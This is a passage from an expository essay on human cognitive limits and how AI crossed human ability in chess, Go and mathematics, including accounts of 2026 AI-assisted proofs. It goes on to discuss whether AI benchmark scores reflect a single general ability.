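Ten bits per second is a limit on deliberate choices, not on how much the brain computes. The rate covers only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. It also repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a brain implant would end up about as fast as a phone call. The ten-bit figure depends on how one estimates predictability, and a 2019 comparison of 17 spoken languages arrived at 39 bits per second for speech. The rate also excludes the processing that keeps a person upright or recognises a face. Estimates of the brain's total activity run from 10^12 to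 10^15 logical operations per second.

Both limits restrict what one person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280, according to *Topic Modeling*. At 100,000 words each, that is about 730 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 15,000 times as much text.

### How experts get around the limit

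Experts remember more by treating groups of things as single items. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master recognized familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group, which psychologists call a chunk, as one item, but did not have a better memory in general.

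Practice can greatly extend memory span. K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student who could at first repeat seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and turned the digits into race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

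Chunking therefore does not raise the limit of about four items. An expert's items each contain more, but only in the field where the expert has learned the chunks. Simon estimated that a chess master needs tens of thousands of chunks.

### What writing, tools and other people add

Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Libraries, diagrams and computers do the same on a larger scale. They remove the limits on how much a person can store and how fast a person can calculate, but not the limit on how much a person can consider at once. A mathematician can look up any published theorem, but has to have two of them in mind together to notice that one would help to prove the other.

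Groups can overcome some of the limits of individual thought. In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. A few strong young players advised them, and others posted long analyses online. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, though not better than Kasparov. An ordinary chess program on a phone would now beat both the crowd and Kasparov.

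Members of a group still have to tell one another what they know, at the speed of speech and reading. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. None of them could have proved it alone, but only a handful of people have ever understood the whole proof, and mathematicians worried about who would understand it when those few retired.

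AI systems have some of these limits too, but their developers can loosen them. They can let a model accept longer inputs, and copies of a model can exchange whole documents in seconds.

### How wide the human range is

If human limits are roughly the same for everybody, the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one may be tiny on the scale of possible minds. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both illustrate this with a line on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, far beyond the mouse and the chimpanzee. A machine that reached the village idiot's level would pass Einstein almost at once.

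Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the argument that because human brains are similar, a machine that matches the least capable people will soon match the most capable. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. Someone building the first motor car might conclude that once it could keep up with the slowest rocket car, it would soon match the fastest, but turning it into a rocket car might take two centuries. Similarly, the cleverest people's brains may be no better designed than other people's, but have fewer faults.

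Harmful mutations could produce such faults. New ones keep appearing while natural selection removes them, so people carry different numbers of them and differ in ability. These differences would exist however hard it was to improve on the human design, so the range of human ability is weak evidence of how quickly engineers could cross it. Grace acknowledges that this conclusion would change if the harm done by one mutation matched the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer person.

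One reader asked Grace whether computers might also become better copies of the same design quite quickly. She answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best design anyone has, and that it would be strange if researchers had a good design and only broken copies of it. This answer now looks wrong. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many adjustable parameters, and it was far more capable. Builders of neural networks often have a design that would work much better with more hardware and data. Her objection to the original argument still holds, because that argument relied only on the similarity of human brains. In reply to another reader, she agreed that AI far beyond human ability was likely, so her disagreement was about how fast machines would cross the human range.

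The record shows how long some crossings took.

| Task | Machine at an ordinary human level | Machine past the best people compared | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack beat a rated tournament player | 1997: Deep Blue beat Kasparov | 30 |
| Go | About 2010: programs played like solid amateurs | 2017: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 7 |
| Labelling photographs in the ImageNet test | 2013: the winning program made about 12% errors, like the weaker of two people tested | 2015: a program beat the better one, who made 5.1% | 2 |
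| Mathematics | 2021: an OpenAI system scored 55% on school word problems, where children of 9 to 12 scored 60% | 2026: Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis | 5 |

These figures depend on where one starts counting. Go programs could beat complete beginners in the 1980s, so counting from then, that crossing took more than 30 years. Two people are also a poor sample of human ability to label photographs, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Still, none of the crossings was instant. The slow ones came from programs that people improved by hand, and the fast ones came from neural networks that learned from large amounts of data, at a time when companies were spending heavily on them.

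Chess also allows a rough measurement of the range of human ability. The Elo rating system predicts that a player rated D points below an opponent will score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. An average tournament player is rated about 1,500, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. The best programs are rated about 3,600, though on lists in which they mostly play one another. At his peak, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against them. But the gap of about 1,400 rating points between him and the average tournament player is about twice the gap of 700 between him and the programs, so at least in chess, human ability covers a large part of the scale.

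### Grandmasters and Go professionals as pupils

A machine may play better than people because its ideas are beyond human understanding, or because nobody had thought of them. One way to find out which is to try teaching the ideas to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

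AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in this space of numbers that separated AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from those it considered and rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves in new positions after studying examples of it. It was new if AlphaZero's own games expressed it better than a collection of human games did.

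Four top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried fresh positions illustrating the same ideas. All four did better on the fresh positions. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that chess players lack, but that people can learn it. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice at that sort of puzzle. The researchers had also removed any concepts that the weaker network could not learn, so the study shows that people can learn some of what gives the machine its advantage, but not how much is beyond them.

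Evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. This took 58 billion simulated positions, or about 10,000 for each human move. The researchers treated a small difference between the two chances as a sign of a good decision.

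Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became more closely linked with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs freed players from traditional ways of playing. The timing fits, but the study compares periods, so it can't fully separate the effect of the programs from other changes in how professionals trained. Players could also have memorised some of the machine's moves without understanding them. Even so, some of the apparent limit on human play came from custom.

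Professionals have not caught up with the programs, so human convention alone does not explain the remaining gap. A person at the board cannot examine thousands of positions before each move, however good their concepts are. The programs are far better than people on average, but not in every position. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere, exploiting a weakness that another AI system had found.

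### The Riemann hypothesis

People learned from machines that had already beaten them at chess and Go. In mathematics, machines have recently found things that people had sought for generations. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that errors of this kind never grow much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. The size of the errors depends on the zeros of a function called zeta, and the hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line.

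On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The two had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations of it. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

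1. Add up suitably weighted primes and prime powers, and subtract the expected total. The remainder measures how far the primes stray from regularity.
2. Show that certain combinations of these remainders stay below a ceiling slightly higher than the square root of x, for every x in some stretches of numbers as far out as one likes.
3. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push a combination through that ceiling. No such zero can therefore exist.
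4. Use the symmetry of zeta, whose zeros come in mirror-image pairs across the line. With none on the right, there are none on the left.

The ceiling is the hard estimate. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument depends on a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations, and that Claude determined how many there should be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the number of transformations was about √X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

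The proof came as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why it is not circular for one program to check another's work. The part of Lean that does the checking is small and follows fixed logical rules, unlike a language model. Programmers have also written independent versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also explains why the theorems as written in Lean express the hypothesis.

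The proof may show that there is room above human ability, since people had failed for 167 years and this work took six weeks. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to take much longer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. But an expert with years of preparation chose the approach, so the result measures what the expert and the AI could do together.

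A human proof might also have come later. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on a different route for almost 12 years without AI, and Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Masullo's 940-page draft online within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that readers soon found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. The draft therefore doesn't show whether people could have proved the hypothesis without AI.

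The proof draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics, from elliptic curves to several kinds of symmetry, and Alpöge said it needed far more than he had imagined as a student. Limits on reading and memory would hurt people most on a problem like this. A model that has absorbed much of the literature can try a connection between two distant fields without first spending years on each. Claude's advantage may lie more in breadth and speed than in having thoughts that a person could not.

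### Whether people can follow it

Nobody could read the original proof. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that he had padded it. The real length was 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

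On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. IT Home's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument had taken up only 6.6% of the first version, while the rest built mathematical tools that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers had removed only about 8% by deleting unused code. Sernau and Claude instead expanded all the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across its former divisions and divided it up again. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and no mathematician had read it through when they released it.

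Explanations written for human readers followed within days. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the hard estimate, but reduces that estimate to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page paper by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, appeared on 2 December. It proves that the hypothesis follows if a certain weighted sum over primes, sampled only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), stays below a given bound. It relies on the Lean proof for the bound itself. According to MeteoWeb, Holtz wrote the paper with help from ChatGPT. A team in Zagreb used its own AI tools to turn the code into a readable article, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* lists two fuller accounts, of 1,687 and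 1,155 pages, which nobody had yet fully reviewed.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that a proof nobody can understand is a proof in the full sense. They want proofs to be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value, but it does not make the theorem any less certain. The gap in understanding was also closing two weeks after the release. People now understand the easier part of the argument but depend on the machine for the hard part. If they eventually follow all of it, the proof will have been long and hard to find, but not closed to human minds in McGinn's sense. If it stays beyond them after years of simplification, that would be much better evidence for such a limit than anything in chess.

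### Five pages on invariant subspaces

On 2 December, Anthropic released a nearly opposite kind of result. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space, in a way that respects addition and scaling. Stretching a flat sheet sideways, for example, moves most points but maps the horizontal line through the centre onto itself, so that line is an invariant subspace. If the coordinates are complex numbers and the space has a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace of this kind.

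The problem was whether this remains true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, whose points can be written as endless lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. One simple operator moves every entry in the list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. The lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because shifting any of them gives another list that begins with zero. For decades nobody could prove that every operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space, or find an operator that doesn't. (A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.) Per Enflo found counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s. In 2023 he posted a paper arguing that there are none in Hilbert spaces.

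An internal Claude research model built an operator on a Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Such a subspace is called invariant. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes the construction. Claude worked through larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, using operators that eventually send everything to zero. For example, one turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). Claude joined these spaces into an increasingly complicated system, with small changes so that the operators approached a limit on the infinite-dimensional space. Every finite stage must have an invariant subspace, so an operator without one could appear only in the limit.

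The paper is five pages long and passed a machine check, as Antipov (2026) reported the next day in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version from scratch and ran three independent checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces rather than a space where counterexamples were already known.

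A specialist can read the five-page argument in a few days, so people could have found it but had not. The same is true of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when functions can be reversed, which Alpöge found with the public model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the counterexample fits in a single post on X. Nine years earlier, someone on a mathematics forum had remarked that a smart undergraduate might simply write down such a formula.

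Short answers that everyone missed suggest that human mathematics, like human Go, was some way short of the best that humans could do. These answers don't require a different kind of mind, but a mind that only searched better than ours could still outdo us at a great many things.

### A general model at the top of one field

Deep Blue and AlphaZero were limited to board games, but people use the public versions of Claude for writing, programming and many other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to win, so it matters that a general model like Claude reached the top of a field as demanding as mathematics. Part of that work was programming, because the 17 million lines of Lean it wrote are both programs and proofs.

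But the models behind the Riemann and invariant-subspace results were internal, and outsiders don't know how much of their training was devoted to mathematics. Progress was also sudden. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, though it had improved a related result about the zeta function. Three months later the problem was solved, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's guidance.

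Yudkowsky thinks the methods will extend further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that they should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. *Understanding AI*, however, raises the possibility that such ability does not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding.

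Both views fit what happened. A proof checker can verify a proof quickly and with certainty, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. A wedding plan can't be checked that way, and a couple wouldn't hold the wedding repeatedly to find out which plan works.

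## Whether AI benchmark scores reflect one ability

Claude's results in mathematics do not show whether a model that improves at checkable problems also improves at planning a wedding. Researchers have tried to find out with the method psychologists use on people. They treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test, then check whether the models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

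AI models differ from human test-takers in three ways that could each make benchmark scores rise together, even if the models had no single ability that the benchmarks measured. Engineers design each model to improve on earlier ones, most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know which benchmarks customers will look at.

### A stronger general factor than in people

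Ilić and Gignac (2023) made an early study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The version they published in 2024 covers 591 language models and 12 tests, including school mathematics problems, questions about history passages, and everyday scenes that the model has to continue sensibly. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed the many that were near-copies of others.

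Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, which is also more than *g* accounts for in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities, as in theories of human intelligence (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), but a model that included them gave impossible results, such as negative variances. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably.

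Ilić and Gignac offer some reasons why the factor might look stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or distracted, and half of the tests had more than 500 questions, so most scores contained little random error to weaken the correlations. The tests were also narrow, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has absorbed in training.

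Later studies found different numbers of factors behind benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of only 29 models, which found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

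The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. It too found a strong general factor, with a smaller factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. The instruction-following factor depended little on size and mainly on how developers had tuned the model after pretraining. Some kinds of tuning that improved instruction-following were associated with worse scores on a test of flexible reasoning, so developers may sometimes trade one ability for another.

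Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are altered or merged versions of a few base models, so scores from 4,000 entries contain much less information than scores from 4,000 people would. After they allowed for this and for other noise, only one of the models in the top 1% of the public ranking stayed there, though about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in that group. The general factor therefore identifies strong models reasonably well but does not reliably identify the best one.

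### Old models and new ones

Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Reading and arithmetic scores would also correlate strongly among children aged six to sixteen, mostly because older children are better at both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar warning about its own comparison of 15 benchmarks, in which the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

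In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores.

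Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. If the trend predicted 70% for a model when it was released and it scored 80%, it counted as 10 points ahead. The five benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share fell to about 77%, which matches the formula for equally correlated tests, (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5. So a model that was ahead of the trend on one benchmark was usually ahead on the others too. It might have had better general ability, or its developer might have had more money and hardware than others.

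The paper's title refers to the share falling over time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks in each period.

| Period | Models | First component's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He concludes that developers followed the same recipe of larger models and more data until early 2024, then began to specialise in reasoning, coding or tool use. The drop to 64% is weak evidence for this because it rests on four models, too few for his significance test. When he instead pooled all models released up to each date, the share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. However, that pool mixes old and new models, so the share also reflects change over time.

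His best evidence of a decline comes from the five-benchmark version, in which the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. The fall could also have happened because the leading models were close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks by 2024. When all the models score between 90% and 95%, chance accounts for more of the differences, so correlations fall even if no developer has specialised.

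Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that gains in one ability came at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. If we measure a student's five exam marks from that student's own average, the differences add up to zero, so a mark above the average in one subject requires one below it in another. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average remaining correlation has to be near −0.25.

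The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative. But there were only 19 models, and no second component was larger than those in randomly shuffled data.

### One company's models and two explanations

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on a much more varied set of tests, including ones in which models operate a computer, watch videos or play the factory-building game Factorio. The first component captured about half of the variance, with a positive weight on every benchmark listed. That is far below Krakauer's 90%, but he used only five benchmarks. With dozens of benchmarks, a share of one half corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5, roughly the figure for human mental tests. Many models had not taken many of the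 tests, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

A second component was borderline statistically significant. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic deliberately shaped Claude this way by concentrating on coding. The weakness at hard mathematics did not last, since a year later a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

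Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers who improve it improve performance on all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

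Benchmark scores can look the same whether AI systems have one general ability or several separate skills. Suppose developers train five skills separately, and half of the variation in each skill comes from the developer's total budget and half from luck with that skill. Any two skills will then correlate at 0.5, because companies with large budgets tend to do well at both. The first principal component will capture 60% of the variance, just as it would if half the variation in each test came from a single general ability, even though work on one skill would not improve the other four.

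Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which no single ability controls everything. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability did. But that material might still bring wide benefits. A better test would be whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow the general component. Outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for the models, though, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

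Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability matters for forecasts. If scores rise together only because developers invest in each skill, models could still improve at nearly everything and could in time exceed people at nearly everything. But the improvement would continue only as long as developers could pay for suitable data and computing power for each skill.

### How many scores become one number

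The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, so early and late models often have no benchmark in common. The index links them through models that took both an old test and a new one. Its formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

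- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

If the slope is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit above it, 88% at two units above, and 27% at one unit below.

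Suppose a model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's capability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. A model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is therefore two units more capable than one that scores 50% on the old benchmark, even if the two models never took the same test.

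Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. According to Epoch AI, the current version of the index uses each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four results. It also leaves out models from before 2023, for which there are few data.

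Because the formula allows each model only one capability number, evidence for a single ability must come from how well the formula predicts actual scores, not from the existence of the index. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation on average. It did worse where models had particular strengths. For example, Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

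### People and models on four scales

A single scale fails badly when it includes people as well as models. Ordinary adults find the puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus easy but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. An extension of the index published in September 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, alongside the models. For each benchmark, the method finds a weight for each ability, adds up the weighted abilities, and puts the total through an S-shaped curve like the one above.

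The researchers named the four scales after the benchmarks that depend most on each.

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles; predicting where a ball will fall | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions; hard mathematics | Above every group of people |
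| Agentic capabilities | Long software and remote-work tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | Tests that developers have mostly stopped running | Below people, but no leading model has taken the tests that define this scale best |

Benchmark scores may overstate AI's lead over people in science. On one set of graduate-level questions, skilled generalists scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. But nearly every model since 2023 ranks above all the groups of people on this scale, even though many of those models were plainly worse than scientists at doing science. The researchers think the scale rewards recall across a whole field, which no human expert has.

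The researchers predicted held-back scores far better by assuming four abilities than by assuming one. They had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. With so few data, repeated runs of the method gave different sets of scales. To make the runs agree, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every ability, that a committee is at least as good as one of its members, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before. Where a recent model has few scores, some of its apparent progress therefore comes from the last assumption.

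Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. In those runs, people did much worse on the agentic scale and better on fluid intelligence, where the best models were still behind the average person. Both placements fitted the scores equally well, so the comparison between models and people on these two scales is uncertain. Better data on human performance would do more to settle it than another test of models.

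The method also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores, this is not true of some abilities, because a failure of attention can spoil a task whatever the person's other strengths. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all of its abilities at once, but its estimates did not converge. Nobody has yet shown from these data whether AI models have such bottlenecks.

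### Why the units have no fixed size

The common claims that AI is getting twice as intelligent or that its progress is accelerating both require a scale with equal steps, such as Celsius. "Twice" also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability has even equal steps.

The ECI has no true zero, so percentage differences between models' scores are not meaningful. In an early version, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the release, so GPT-5's score was 35% to 46% higher. Epoch AI later rescaled the index to make the scores 150 and 130, which made GPT-5's score 15% higher.

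Epoch AI says the steps are equal, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the steps come from the choice of the logistic curve. To see this, let S = e^C and B = e^D. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula becomes score = S / (S + B), which gives the same predictions. The table shows three imaginary models on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.

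| Model | Capability as C | Capability as S | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Q | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| R | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

If the models came out a year apart, progress would be steady in the C column but accelerating in the S column, where the gain from Q to R is nearly three times the gain from P to Q. Both columns put the three models in the same order and predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could show which column is right.

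Lewis accepts that reasonable changes to the shape of the curve would barely change the overall picture of the index. If Epoch AI replaced every model's score with its rank, the ranks would correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. But ranks would be an odd scale for measuring progress, because a company would seem to make a hundred steps if it released a hundred small updates in a year, and only one if it released just the final version.

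Lewis thinks something similar may affect the index itself. Benchmark writers try to separate the models that exist at the time, so the tests change along with the models. The index showed faster progress from about 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new reasoning and coding benchmarks appeared at the same time, and he calculates that these separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. Progress may have looked faster because the tests had moved towards what the new models did best. He calls this far from conclusive, since the same figures would also fit a real acceleration.

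Other measures have natural units but raise the same difficulty. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Lewis's example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If each minute counted equally, the 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counted equally, the gain would be about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight for the rise from one minute to 293. Neither a minute nor a doubling is a unit of intelligence. Prediction accuracy, as in pretraining loss, also has exact units, and Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

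This does only limited damage to the idea of superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people, and "greatly" can have a definite meaning within one field. A chess program that almost never loses to the world champion greatly exceeds people at chess, and a system that does a year's research in a week greatly exceeds them in speed. Lewis recommends using specific measures like these to answer broad questions about AI, such as counting incidents to find out whether it is a major risk to computer security. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking particular milestones. A definition that covers many fields would then need to list them and set a standard for each.

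### What follows from the correlations

A language model's scores on a few benchmarks help predict its scores on others, so developers' successes in different skills are related. This helps people choose a model or judge a new one. In a comment on *General capability*, Lewis agrees that the pattern partly supports a general sense of "more capable".

However, this pattern depends on which models are in the table, and nearly all of them are language models that companies built to do many things. A table with many single-purpose programs like Deep Blue and AlphaFold would have much weaker correlations. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field. Because the data include few specialists, they cannot be used to test Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that specialists will win.

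The cause of the correlations is also unclear. Models that are larger, newer or from richer companies tend to score higher on many benchmarks, and these are often the same models. To separate the possible causes, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same, for example by training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on law.

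## Whether training one thing improves everything

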